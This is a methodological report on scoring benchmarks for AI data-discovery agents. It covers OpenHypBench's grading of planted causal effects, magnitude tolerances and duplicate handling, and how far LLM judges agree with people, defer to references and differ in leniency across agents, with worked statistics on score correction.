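τ = E[Y | do(T = t<sub>1</sub>), c] − E[Y | do(T = t<sub>0</sub>), c]

Y is the outcome (1 or 0), T is the variable that the evaluator forces to the values t<sub>1</sub> and t<sub>0</sub>, and c is any condition in the finding, such as "for monthly customers". E means the average.

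The agent can't run these interventions, so it has to estimate the six points from the table, for example by comparing active and inactive customers who have the same contract. If it reports ten, it has described the table correctly, but its finding fails.

### From a finding to a score

OpenHypBench divides a claim into the same five parts as the first section, but calls the context the "condition". The variables, form and condition determine which effect the claim is about, while direction and magnitude determine only whether the claim is correct. Claims A, C and D are therefore about the same effect, and at most one of them can be right. Claim B has a different form, so it counts as a claim about a different effect.

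The grading has six steps:

1. A program parses the fields. If it fails, Claude Opus 4.8 tries, but in the reported experiments this was never necessary.
2. The evaluator removes duplicates. When several findings are about the same effect, it keeps the first, whether or not that one is correct.
3. It plans an experiment for each remaining finding and runs it on the hidden model with 60,000 paired samples.
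4. It compares the result with the finding's form, direction, condition and magnitude. The magnitude must be within 10 percent of the measured effect. A finding that passes is "supported" and counts toward precision.
5. It shortlists supported findings against the planted effects, using the variables, the shape of the response, the condition and the magnitude.
6. Claude Opus 4.8 decides whether a shortlisted finding is equivalent to a planted effect. Each planted effect counts only once toward recall.

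Pairing presumably means the same simulated customers appear in both runs with the same random draws, so most of the noise cancels. For a six-point effect, the standard error is then about 0.1 points. With two separate groups of 60,000, it would be 0.24, which is uncomfortably large for a tolerance of 0.6.

The evaluator rejects an experiment if the variable being forced affects the experiment's condition. Suppose the shop sends a discount code to customers who have been inactive for 47 days, and an agent makes a claim about "customers who received the code". Forcing the number of inactive days would change who receives the code, so the two runs would include different people.

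It is less clear how the evaluator handles functional form. Agents submit a sentence along with the variables, direction, magnitude and condition, but they don't have to name the form. The evaluator infers the form from the description of the relationship, and *Searching for What Matters* doesn't explain how. The paper also gives no tolerance for the position of a threshold, so it is unclear how far from day 47 a reported step could be and still pass.

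#### Grading A to E

Only A passes every check, assuming 49 days is close enough. B fails on form, C on magnitude and D on direction, and E is too vague to test, so all four score zero. MechHypoBench doesn't distinguish C from A, and P-Bench accepts D, so this rule detects errors that those benchmarks miss. But it can't rank the four failing answers, so it satisfies neither the manager, who prefers C, nor the statistician, who prefers E.

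An agent couldn't submit E as written, because the benchmark requires a direction and a magnitude. An agent that knows only that two columns are related has to guess both or leave the finding out. B would also need a number, as in "leaving rises steadily, by six points between day 10 and day 90". That version would have the correct direction and magnitude, so only the check on form could reject it.

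### When are two findings the same?

Removing duplicates before testing discourages hedging. On InsightBench, an agent that doesn't know which way an effect goes does best to report both directions. On OpenHypBench, if it reports D and then A, the evaluator keeps D and discards A, and the agent gets no credit. It can still hedge between forms by submitting both A and B, but the false one lowers its precision.

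*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) defines "duplicate" differently. Its system explores a dataset without a starting question and pursues hypotheses for which the evidence reverses a language model's prior belief. It tests 500 hypotheses per dataset. To count the distinct ones, it first groups them by the similarity of their embeddings. Before merging two groups, it gives GPT-4o one hypothesis from each and prompts it several times for a yes-or-no answer on whether the two indicate the same statistical behavior. It merges the groups if more than 70 percent of the answers are yes.

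The prompt requires identical contexts, matching variables and equivalent relationships. It has no separate field for magnitude. The two rules would treat these pairs from the shop as follows:

| Pair | OpenHypBench | AutoDiscovery's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A and C (size differs) | same | probably same |
| A and D (direction differs) | same | different |
| A and B (form differs) | different | probably different |
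| A, and A restricted to the north | different | different |

The second row reflects a difference in purpose. OpenHypBench treats A and D as competing answers to one question, while AutoDiscovery treats them as two hypotheses to test. AutoDiscovery could therefore count one surprise twice. If the model predicts that inactive customers leave more and the data show the opposite, testing "they leave more" and testing "they leave less" both reverse its belief.

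To check the procedure, Agarwal and colleagues sampled 120 pairs of hypotheses that it had grouped together. One to three annotators judged each pair, and the researchers report that 91 percent were valid duplicates. Their agreement was 0.75 on Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa. Because every pair came from within a group, this check can reveal false merges but not duplicates that the procedure missed. The annotators' instructions also accepted near-duplicates in meaning, which is a looser standard than GPT-4o's.

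OpenHypBench has no comparable check of its duplicate removal. A mistake there could matter, because wrongly merging two findings discards the second before anyone tests it.

### True findings that nobody planted

Suppose the builder plants only the effect of inactivity on leaving, but another equation makes customers who open the newsletter buy more often. An agent reports that opening the newsletter reduces leaving by two points. This effect isn't on the builder's list, but it is real because it follows from the two equations. The evaluator forces newsletter opening to yes and then to no, regenerates purchases and leaving each time, and finds the same two-point difference. If the agent had named a decoy column instead, forcing its value would not have changed leaving.

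The newsletter finding counts toward precision because precision is the share of the agent's findings that are true. It can't count toward recall, which is the share of a fixed list that the agent found. The list can't include every true statement because a single model implies too many. If inactivity adds six points for all customers, it also adds six points for those in the north, those over 30, and those over 30 in the north.

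*HypoSpace* avoids the problem by using small worlds with a finite set of valid hypotheses, so it can score how many proposals are valid, how many are distinct, and how much of the set the model recovers. In real research, there is usually no easy way to test an unexpected claim. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to rediscover published findings about machine learning and counts any claim that matches no published one as false. It tracks valid results from a different experimental design as a separate kind of false positive and describes them as rare.

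Crediting unplanted truths also lets an agent raise its precision without discovering anything new. Suppose the first section's agent, which had four correct findings out of ten, adds ten true findings that restate the effect of inactivity for ten regions. None is a duplicate, because each has a different condition. Precision rises from 0.4 to 0.7 and F1 from 0.44 to 0.58.

The benchmark's own agent, HypAgent, doesn't seem to have benefited from this. It averaged 26.3 attempts per task, about 395 in total, and 47 percent of its findings were supported. That is at most about 185 supported findings, and it recovered 179 planted effects. Unless one finding can match several planted effects, only about six of its supported findings can have been unplanted. HypAgent may have rarely found true effects that weren't planted, but a lenient judge that matched nearly every shortlisted finding to a planted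 effect would produce the same numbers.

### What a 10 percent tolerance demands

For the shop's six-point effect, 10 percent is 0.6 points, so a finding passes if it claims between 5.4 and 6.6. Whether an agent can be that precise depends on the size of the table. In the simple version of the shop without contracts, the measured difference between two groups of n customers has a standard error of

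√(0.20 × 0.80 / n + 0.26 × 0.74 / n)

With half the customers past day 47, the results are:

| Rows in the table | Standard error | Chance that a correct analysis lands within 0.6 points |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.8 points | 13% |
| 10,000 | 0.84 points | 53% |
| 100,000 | 0.27 points | 98% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08 points | nearly 100% |

On a table the size of InsightBench's, an agent that did everything right would fail this check seven times out of eight. It would need roughly 75,000 rows to pass 95 percent of the time. So the rule is reasonable for OpenHypBench's main tasks, which have at least a million rows, but unsuitable for benchmarks with smaller tables.

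When the researchers varied the number of rows, HypAgent's F1 rose from 0.44 with 10,000 rows to 0.61 with 10 million. They attribute the rise to stronger evidence for testing candidates, but some of it could come from the tolerance alone, because with 10,000 rows even a perfect analysis of a six-point effect fails about half the time.

Large tables can contain small groups too. Suppose an effect applies to only 2 percent of a million customers, and a tenth of those are past day 47. The comparison is then between 2,000 people and 18,000 people, the standard error is about one point, and the chance of passing falls to 44 percent. OpenHypBench sets its thresholds and subgroup boundaries at quantiles of the data, so its groups may never be this small, but the paper doesn't give their sizes.

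Rounding to the nearest whole number can also make a correct answer fail when the effect is under five points. An agent that measures an effect of 3.4 points and writes "three" is off by 12 percent.

More rows don't help if the table lacks the necessary columns. Without the contract column, the raw difference in the shop's table would stay near ten points however many customers it included, and nothing in the table would show that the true effect is six. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) includes effects that the available information can't determine, for which the correct answer is to abstain. The OpenHypBench paper doesn't report a check that the visible columns are enough to determine every planted effect.

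A builder can estimate what a perfect agent would score and publish that ceiling alongside the results. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can stand in for participants in psychology-style studies, did this for its measure of effect size. A replication that matched the true effects exactly would score only about 0.93 out of 1, because the original studies had sampling error. Leban and colleagues did something similar for variables they had replaced with noisy measurements. They estimated how much anyone could recover by training a strong model on true values that agents never see.

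They also score magnitude without a cutoff. A claim of 6.7 points loses a little credit and a claim of 15 loses more, whereas on OpenHypBench both count as wrong. For some tasks the agent gives an interval, and the score depends on its width and on whether it contains the true value. Agents' 95 percent intervals contained the true value less than 95 percent of the time, and three quarters of the misses were intervals in about the right place but too narrow. Agents give only a single number on OpenHypBench, so it can't measure how well they judge the uncertainty of their estimates.

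### Results

HypAgent looks for one effect at a time. After accepting a finding, it subtracts the variation the finding explains and searches what is left. The researchers compared it with eight other methods, and those that use a language model all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypAgent | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Claude Code | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
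| XGBoost and a language model | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| AutoDiscovery | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Language model without code | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| ReAct | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Subgroup analysis | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Correlation mining | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

(XGBoost is a prediction method, used here to rank columns by importance. Its F1 should be about 0.27, given its precision and recall, so one of the three numbers is probably a misprint.)

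HypAgent also had the highest recall when the researchers limited every method to the same number of findings, from one to 25 per task, so its lead doesn't come from submitting more. But it has an advantage because the same team built the agent and the benchmark. HypAgent estimates magnitude as a difference in probability and adjusts for other columns before accepting a finding, both of which the evaluator rewards.

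Correlation mining, which scored zero, lists the columns most correlated with the outcome and claims a simple rise or fall for each. Only 30 of the 351 planted effects resemble a simple rise or fall. The method may well have listed many relevant columns, but the score doesn't measure that.

The monotone threshold, the form in the shop example, was hard for every method. The easiest form was the derived feature, such as a ratio of two columns, where the stronger methods recovered 58 to 84 percent.

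#### What partial credit would have changed

Of HypAgent's 172 misses, the first section mentioned the 87 with the wrong form and the 32 with the wrong magnitude. In the other 53, the agent missed the variable. Other grading rules would have treated many of these as partial successes:

| Rule | HypAgent's recall |
|---|---|
| OpenHypBench's rule | 0.51 |
| Half credit for a wrong magnitude | 0.56 |
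| Magnitude ignored | 0.60 |
| Half credit for a wrong form or magnitude | 0.68 |
| Full credit for a relevant variable | 0.85 |

The last row resembles the first factor in HypoBench's score. By that measure the agent appears to have nearly completed the task, but under the strict rule it is only halfway there. These figures are upper estimates because HypAgent may have encountered a relevant variable during its search without including it in a final finding.

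Partial credit might also narrow HypAgent's lead. The paper breaks down the misses only for HypAgent, but the recall figures limit how much Claude Code could gain. Claude Code recovered about 137 planted effects and missed about 214. With half credit for a wrong form or magnitude, it would match HypAgent's recall only if about 203 of those 214 were near misses, which is unlikely. With full credit for a relevant variable, it would need 161 near misses, or 75 percent. HypAgent's share of near misses is 69 percent, so the two might be close under that rule.

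The breakdown has no category for a wrong direction. HypAgent checks the direction against the data before accepting a finding, so simple mistakes like D should be rare. In a Simpson's reversal, though, the direction in the overall data is misleading, and the researchers may have classified such errors as wrong form.

Wrong form is the largest category, and it relies on the least documented step, in which the evaluator infers the form from the agent's description. In some of the 87 cases, the agent may have described the right form and the evaluator misread it. Reading a sample by hand would show roughly how many.

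### One model wrote the effects and judged the matches

Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the planted effects and also decides whether a finding is equivalent to one of them, and these roles raise different concerns.

The language model that proposed the effects may have made them easy to guess, because the prompt asked for plausible effects and another language model, especially one from the same company, may find the same things plausible. The language model without code saw summaries of the columns and 1,000 sample rows but couldn't calculate anything, yet it recovered a third of the planted effects and did best of all the methods on monotone ones. Even a correct calculation from 1,000 rows would come within 10 percent of a six-point effect only about 18 percent of the time. Either many of the planted effects are much larger than six points, which would make the tolerance easier to meet, or the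 model's guesses tended to match the proposer's choices. The paper doesn't report two tests that would help to separate these explanations: a baseline that saw only the column names, and implausible effects like those in HypoBench's counterintuitive college data.

The judge, Opus 4.8, has less influence than the judges in DiscoveryBench or InsightBench because it sees only findings that have already passed the intervention and resemble a planted effect in their variables, response, condition and magnitude. It can't accept D, which never reaches it, and it doesn't affect precision. But it does determine recall, and the paper reports no comparison of its decisions with those of people or a second model. Running it at temperature zero makes its answers more repeatable but not more accurate.

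Other benchmarks have checked the corresponding step. Wang and colleagues compared their automatic claim matching with human judgments on a third of their reference set and report an F1 of 0.89. *ACED-Bench* (2026) reports the reliability of the parser that translates agents' requests for experiments on a hidden causal model. The parser does no causal reasoning.

*ReplaySCM* (2026) removes the step by asking for working mechanisms instead of sentences. A program runs the submitted mechanisms under new interventions and compares the results with those of the true model. The AI models tested often gave plausible explanations whose mechanisms failed. The approach needs no judge, but so far it covers only small models in which every variable is visible and takes one of two values. It also doesn't test whether an agent can explain its discovery in words.

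OpenHypBench is broader, but its outcomes are also limited to yes or no, so the magnitude of an effect is always a change in probability. A benchmark on customer spending would need a tolerance in either dollars or percentages, and a few very large orders could make the average much harder to estimate.

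## How far judges agree with people and with one another

Suppose a judge accepts finding D, which has the direction of the planted effect backwards, every time someone reruns the grading. The judge is reliable, because its verdict is consistent, but it isn't valid, because the verdict is wrong. Rerunning a judge measures only its reliability, so measuring validity requires findings whose correct grades are already known.

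Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured consistency and position bias in 21 language models that judge which of two answers is better, using about 541,000 judgments. They showed pairs in both orders, so a judge without position bias would pick the first answer half the time. Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts on every run (test-retest reliability of 0.992) but chose one position about 69 percent of the time. A judge that compares one finding with one reference has no positions to favor, but it can have other consistent biases, such as accepting anything on the right topic. Averaging three runs, as *GenoMAS* did, won't remove such a bias.

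Norman and colleagues also warn against raw percentages of agreement. On MT-Bench, where people had picked the better answer or called a tie, judges that matched people about 85 percent of the time had a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which can explain only part of it. If the three verdicts were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and 85 percent agreement would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / 0.67, or 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because the percentage leaves out the pairs that people called a tie and kappa appears to include them. A percentage of agreement is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which items it covers.

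A judge's record on one task also does little to predict its record on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, which records people's preferences, and twentieth on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. Neither task involves matching a finding to a known truth. The researchers switched off the reasoning step in the models that have one, so a current model with reasoning switched on might do better.

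### Agreement with people on research tasks

*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to grading findings. Its agents try to replicate published social-science claims on new data, and a judge compares much of what the agents write with what human researchers wrote.

People and GPT-4o scored 53 pieces of information that agents had extracted from six papers, rating how well each extract matched a reference from 0 to 3. Each extract was scored by three of the four people. GPT-4o's scores correlated strongly with theirs (Spearman 0.86), but ROUGE-L, which only measures shared wording, reached 0.75 on the same extracts. Wording must have been a good guide to the right score for most of them, but it's a very poor guide for D.

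The agents' later work was harder to grade. Nguyen and colleagues took 128 checkpoints from the stages where agents plan a replication, run it and interpret the results, and had three people grade each one. The people agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure like kappa that allows more than two graders) of 0.591. GPT-4o's scores correlated with the people's at 0.659 and GPT-5's at 0.525. The two models correlated with each other at only 0.403.

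The low correlation between the two judges is about what one would expect if their mistakes were unrelated. In that case, it would be roughly the product of their correlations with people, 0.659 × 0.525, or 0.35, and a little higher after allowing for noise in the human scores. Unrelated mistakes partly cancel, so averaging the two judges should help. The three published correlations imply that if both judges' scores were put on the same scale and then averaged, the result would correlate with people at 0.71, better than either judge alone.

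The two judges also differed in severity. An agent running on o3 got 95 out of 100 from GPT-4o for interpreting its results, and 72 from GPT-5. Correlation doesn't measure differences in severity, so two judges' scores can correlate perfectly and still not be directly comparable.

### Half credit

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on the more mechanical task of deciding whether an agent had called the right software tools with the right inputs in the right order. The judges graded four aspects of each answer as 0, 0.5 or 1, and a program computed the correct grades. When the judges could see the correct sequence of calls, pairs of judges agreed on an average of 79.1 percent of grades, with a mean kappa of 0.419.

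The researchers published a full breakdown for the pair of judges that agreed most and the pair that agreed least. These figures come from that breakdown:

| | QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| Grades that differ | 12% | 30% |
| Share of those differences that involve a 0.5 | 95% | 97% |
| One judge gives 0 and the other gives 1 | 0.7% | 0.9% |
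| If either judge gives 0.5, the other does too | 47% | 25% |

Judges often disagreed about what deserved half credit, but they almost never gave opposite grades, with one giving a 0 and another full credit. The low rate of opposite grades is only limited evidence of agreement, because each of these judges gave a 0 only 1 to 3 percent of the time. Zeros are common on DiscoveryBench, so judges would have many more chances to give opposite grades there.

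DiscoveryBench awards 50 out of 100 when a relationship is "similar but more general", and HypoBench has three grades between 0 and 1. If judges treat those grades the way they treated 0.5 here, E could get 50 from one judge and 0 from another. Such differences don't necessarily average out. In the table's second pair, the stricter judge, GPT-OSS-20B, gave an average grade of 0.83, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same outputs an average of 0.89. That gap is six points out of 100, and only about three points separated the best agent from the next two in the 2025 results for DiscoveryBench.

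A benchmark can show how much a score depends on half marks, with no extra grading, by publishing how many findings received each grade. Suppose one agent gets 20 full marks, 30 half marks and 50 zeros, for a score of 35. Its score would be 20 if the half marks counted as zeros and 50 if they counted as full marks. Another agent, with 34 full marks and no half marks, scores 34 however half marks are counted.

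Verma and colleagues also found that agreement among judges rose to 92.6 percent when they couldn't see the correct sequence, because the prompt made full marks the default and the judges mostly gave full marks. Averaging all six judges' scores only matched the best single judge, presumably because the judges failed on the same answers. So combining GPT-4o and GPT-5 might help on *ReplicatorBench*, but a larger panel isn't necessarily better.

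How well a judge ranks can depend on which grades it is compared with. One annotator checked the program's grades on 120 of the hardest answers and accepted 92.7 percent of them. QwQ-32B agreed most closely with the program's grades on those answers but fell to third when the researchers used the annotator's corrected grades instead.

### One overall score or several?

The judge gives a single rating in InsightBench, but grades separate parts in DiscoveryBench and HypoBench. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, compared the two approaches on texts that experts had already graded. In one version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one score. In the other, a language model first split the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, the judge graded the text on those, and the final score was a weighted combination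 of the grades.

The table gives the average error as a share of the grading scale. School students wrote the essays. The other texts are AI models' replies to harmful requests, and the judge rated how far each model complied.

| Judge | Essays, one score | Essays, split | Harmful requests, one score | Harmful requests, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.098 | 0.235 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 | 0.142 | 0.114 | 0.218 |
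| GPT-4o | 0.119 | 0.155 | 0.105 | 0.196 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 | 0.167 | 0.146 | 0.251 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.133 | 0.387 |

One overall score had the lower error in all ten comparisons, although the difference for GPT-4.1 on essays is negligible. (RAND's headline figure, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, is for a different comparison. It measures the single rubric against weaker judge models, not against split criteria.)

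This is good evidence against splitting a rubric automatically, but weaker evidence against grading the parts of a planted effect separately. The experts had given each essay one overall grade, so a judge that gives one overall grade is doing the same task. The split version also used weights tuned on artificial examples, and Dev and colleagues suspect that the tuning overfitted those examples. A planted effect, by contrast, already has parts, each with a right answer.

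RAND's closest test to that situation used 48 answers to biology questions, for which experts had listed the items a good answer should contain. Checking the items one at a time reduced the error for the three cheaper models, most of all for Claude 3.5 Haiku (from 0.263 to 0.155). It raised the error slightly for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but those increases could easily be due to chance. On a test of agents that order DNA online, every model did worse when checking items one at a time than when giving a single score.

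Verma and colleagues found that judges usually graded more accurately with separate instructions for each aspect than with a free-form prompt. The separate instructions brought one judge 4.8 to 6.5 points closer to the correct grades. They brought a second judge, which graded a weaker agent, 3.9 points closer on easy tasks and 2.4 points closer on medium ones, but the free-form prompt worked slightly better on hard tasks.

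Separate grades are useful even if they are a bit less accurate, because they show where an agent failed. A builder could use the overall verdict for the score and the separate grades for diagnosis, and have a person read the findings where the two conflict. The builder should also divide the planted effect into parts in advance instead of leaving that to the judge, as DiscoveryBench does.

### Judges that overrule the reference

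A judge may also ignore a reference that contradicts the answer it would give itself. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) took questions with known answers and replaced the reference answer with a wrong one. They then gave the judge two candidate answers, one matching the original reference and one matching the replacement. They instructed the judge to grade against the reference in the prompt, so it should have accepted only the second.

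On school science questions, GPT-4o graded 98.5 percent of answers correctly with the original reference answer, but only 49.8 percent, about what a coin flip would get, when a randomly chosen answer replaced it. With a wrong but plausible replacement, it got 77.1 percent. Most of the errors across judges came from rejecting answers that matched the new reference. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6 to 95.3 percent with random replacements, and turning on reasoning raised a Qwen3 model from 49.3 to 85.2 percent. Changing the instructions didn't solve the problem. The drop nearly disappeared when the replacement agreed with the judge's own knowledge, which suggests that the judges could do the task but relied more on that knowledge than on the reference.

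When a planted effect is implausible on purpose, a judge might reject a correct finding because it sounds absurd. HypoBench's judge, GPT-4o, might have done this with the counterintuitive college data. It can't have done so every time, since most of the agents got credit for the simpler counterintuitive rules. It is hard to say whether this contributed to the very low scores on the complex ones. A newer judge would be safer, and the builder can check for this problem by having the judge grade each reference sentence against itself, which should always earn full marks.

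Verma and colleagues ran a similar test, giving two judges the correct sequence from a different task. Both judges' agreement with the true grades stayed within two points of what it had been with the right reference, although a judge that compared the answers with the wrong reference would have marked nearly all of them wrong. The researchers conclude that Gemini 2.5 Pro anchors on any reference it sees, but the result also suggests that neither judge was using the reference much.

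### Which benchmarks have checked their judges?

| Benchmark | Published check on the judge |
|---|---|
| HypoBench | two people graded 100 pairs of findings and true hypotheses |
| InsightEval | ten experts scored agents' results on 30 entries |
| InsightBench | a second language model graded ten of the tables |
| *Conditional Hypothesis Generation* | a second language model labeled 600 pairs of texts and descriptions |
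| MechHypoBench | ten reviewers rated the tasks, but not the interpreter's reading of agents' hypotheses |
| DiscoveryBench | no comparison with people in the 2024 paper |
| OpenHypBench | no comparison with people reported for the matching step |

Other teams have filled some of the gaps. Using government data, Hasegawa and colleagues had three people check their version of InsightBench's score. AutoDiscovery and FIRE-Bench, which don't plant effects, compared their matching steps with human judgments.

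HypoBench's check is the most useful of these for planted effects because it compares individual grades and reports features and relationships separately. But a kappa of 0.64 for relationships doesn't show which mistakes GPT-4o made. GPT-4o could get the same kappa by catching every reversed direction and missing every wrong number, or by doing the opposite.

### Changing one part at a time

Planted effects allow a more informative test. The builder knows the true statement, so a program can change one part of it at a time and record how often the judge accepts each version. The builder can rerun the equations to confirm that each altered statement is false, so nobody has to grade them by hand.

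In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on a different question, whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. They made small edits to claims, had three people confirm which edits changed what the evidence would support, and measured how often seven judges changed their verdicts.

| Edit | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Strengthening a quantifier (such as "some" to "most") | 45% |
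| Removing the condition under which the effect held | 38% |
| Widening the population | 30% |
| Removing a hedge such as "may" | 21% |
| Reordering clauses | 8% |
| Changing the register | 5% |
| Changing the format | 3% |

Ideally the first four figures would be 100 percent and the last three zero. The judges were good at ignoring changes that didn't matter, but they missed most of the ones that did. They overlooked a removed condition, which this report calls a change of context, 62 percent of the time. Judges should do better when a reference sentence states the condition, so these rates don't carry over to DiscoveryBench or HypoBench.

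Tests with negation and numbers exist for other tasks. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tests judges that grade answers based on source documents. It changes one value in the sources, such as 48 percent to 35 percent, so that a faithful answer would have to change too. Only 15 of its 300 altered records involve negation or modality. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), a judge's grades for answers to negated questions closely tracked those of three human annotators. This is mildly encouraging for D, although spotting a "not" in a question is different from noticing that "falls" should be "rises".

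In the test for planted effects, the true statement could be that, for all customers, going more than 47 days without a purchase raises the chance of leaving by 6 percentage points.

| Part changed | Altered statement | Correct verdict | Statements needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording only | after 47 days without buying, any customer is six points likelier to leave | accept | 457 |
| Sign | it lowers the chance by 6 points | reject | 457 |
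| Size | it raises the chance by 15 points | reject | 457 |
| Form | the chance rises in a straight line from the first day, by 6 points in total | reject | 457 |
| Condition | it raises the chance by 6 points, but only for monthly customers | reject | 457 |

The judge's true-positive rate is the share of reworded statements it accepts. Its false-positive rate for each type of error is the share of statements it accepts in that error's row. Both rates are necessary because a judge that rejects everything has no false positives.

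The sample size comes from the usual formula for a proportion. To estimate a false-positive rate of 5 percent to within 2 points, with 95 percent confidence, the builder needs

n = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² ≈ 457

altered statements for each type of error, or 2,285 for the whole table. If the judge turns out to accept 20 percent of the statements in a row, the margin for that row grows to 3.7 points, which is still precise enough to show that the judge has a problem. The statements should come from different planted effects, because ten versions of the shop example would mostly test whether the judge understands the shop. *Searching for What Matters* has 351 planted effects, enough for a margin of 2.3 points. DiscoveryBench's 903 synthetic tasks would be plenty, provided someone first checks that the sentences match the code.

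The altered statements need careful wording. "It raises the chance by 6 points for monthly customers" is also true if the effect holds for everyone, so the version with a changed condition needs the word "only". The version with a changed form has to specify a straight line, because "rises steadily" is ambiguous. Rewording can also change the meaning by accident. When Chen and colleagues had a model pad claims with harmless filler, it added phrases like "as is well known", and most annotators thought that 67 percent of one batch of 46 now claimed something different. A filter for such phrases cut that to 11 percent. People should read at least a sample of the reworded statements.

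The wrong statements also shouldn't be recognizable by their style. Chen and colleagues found that simple programs using only surface features, such as length, could reproduce 55 to 67 percent of the labels in five public datasets for testing judges. In the table above, the false statements mostly reuse the reference's words and the true one doesn't, so a judge could score well by rejecting close copies. Making each change twice, once in the original wording and once in new wording, would prevent this.

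Three additions would cover the problems described earlier in this section. Deleting the number or the threshold, instead of changing it, would show whether a judge gives half credit when it should. Trying several wrong sizes, such as 7, 9 and 15 points, would show how large an error has to be before the judge marks it down. Including some implausible effects would show whether the judge still grades against the reference when the reference seems wrong.

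The test can't replace human grading of real findings, because agents often make several errors at once and write long paragraphs in which the claim is hard to find. A judge that accepts 5 percent of the test's simple false statements may accept a larger share of the false findings that agents write, and that share may vary from agent to agent.

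## Judge errors that differ from agent to agent

The test with altered statements measures one true-positive rate and one false-positive rate for a judge. Those two rates are enough to rank agents only if they are the same for every agent. If the judge accepts one agent's mistakes more often than another's, it can rank the worse agent higher, no matter how many findings it grades.

### From the true score to the reported score

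Suppose a share p of an agent's findings are truly correct. The judge accepts some of those (its true-positive rate, TPR) and some of the wrong ones (its false-positive rate, FPR). The score it reports is

reported score = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p

The difference TPR − FPR is called Youden's J. If the judge has the same error rates for two agents, FPR cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, and the reported gap is J times the true gap. For example, a judge that accepts 90 percent of right findings and 10 percent of wrong ones has a J of 0.8. Agents that are right 40 and 35 percent of the time then score 42 and 38 percent, so the gap shrinks from five points to four. The order stays correct whenever J is positive, meaning the judge accepts right findings more often than wrong ones. At a J of zero all agents tie, and below zero the order reverses.

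Judge errors can make the reported score too high or too low, depending on the agent's true score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 90 percent of right answers (its true positive rate, or TPR) and 30 percent of wrong ones (its false positive rate, or FPR). This judge overrates every agent whose true score is below 75 percent and underrates every agent above that. Agents usually score low on discovery benchmarks, so false acceptances matter most on them. For an agent that is right 10 percent of the time, one extra point of FPR moves the score nine times as much as one extra point of TPR.

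### How the worse agent comes first

A judge may treat two agents differently if agent Y's wrong findings are vaguer than agent X's. X's finding that "beyond 47 days leaving falls by six points" is plainly wrong, but a lenient judge might accept Y's "inactivity plays a role in retention for some customers" as a match.

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Findings that are right | 40% | 35% |
| Right findings the judge accepts | 90% | 90% |
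| Wrong findings the judge accepts | 5% | 15% |
| Reported score | 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 39.0% | 0.35 × 0.90 + 0.65 × 0.15 = 41.25% |

X is five points better than Y, but the judge scores it 2.25 points lower. If the judge had the same error rates for both agents as it has for X, it would report X ahead by 0.85 × 5 = 4.25 points. But it is more lenient with Y's wrong findings, which adds 0.65 × 10 = 6.5 points to Y's score and puts Y ahead. The order flips when the judge accepts more than 11.5 percent of Y's wrong findings. This can happen even when both agents are graded by the same judge with the same prompt, and grading more findings makes the wrong order look more certain.

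### Correcting the score

Solving the formula for p gives a correction:

p = (reported score − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on medical screening tests. With Y's own error rates, it gives (0.4125 − 0.15) / 0.75, or 35 percent, which is correct. With X's rates, it gives (0.4125 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 42.6 percent, which is 7.6 points too high, compared with 6.25 points for the raw score.

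The correction makes the error worse because it leaves the 6.5 points of extra leniency in the score and then divides them by J. They become 7.6 points with a J of 0.85 and would become almost 22 with a J of 0.3.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this kind of error can reverse the ranking of two real models. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of two judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models widened those gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's (a J of 0.09 against 0.38 for one judge, and 0.18 against 0.53 for the other).

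Lee and colleagues recommend reusing error rates because, if the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is right, the correction still works when the new agent is much better or worse than the old one. Their argument is sound given that assumption, but whether real judges satisfy it is disputed.

### Testing the assumption on real agents

The main hypothesis (H1) of *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) is that a judge's verdicts depend on which agent did the work, even when the task and the true outcome are the same. Li tests this on three datasets in which something other than the judge determines whether an agent succeeded. For example, Li takes all the failed attempts at one task and shuffles the agents' names among them. If the judge treats every agent's failures alike, the shuffled data should look like the real data.

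| Dataset | What the judges graded | Source of the true outcome | Judges for which the test found a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
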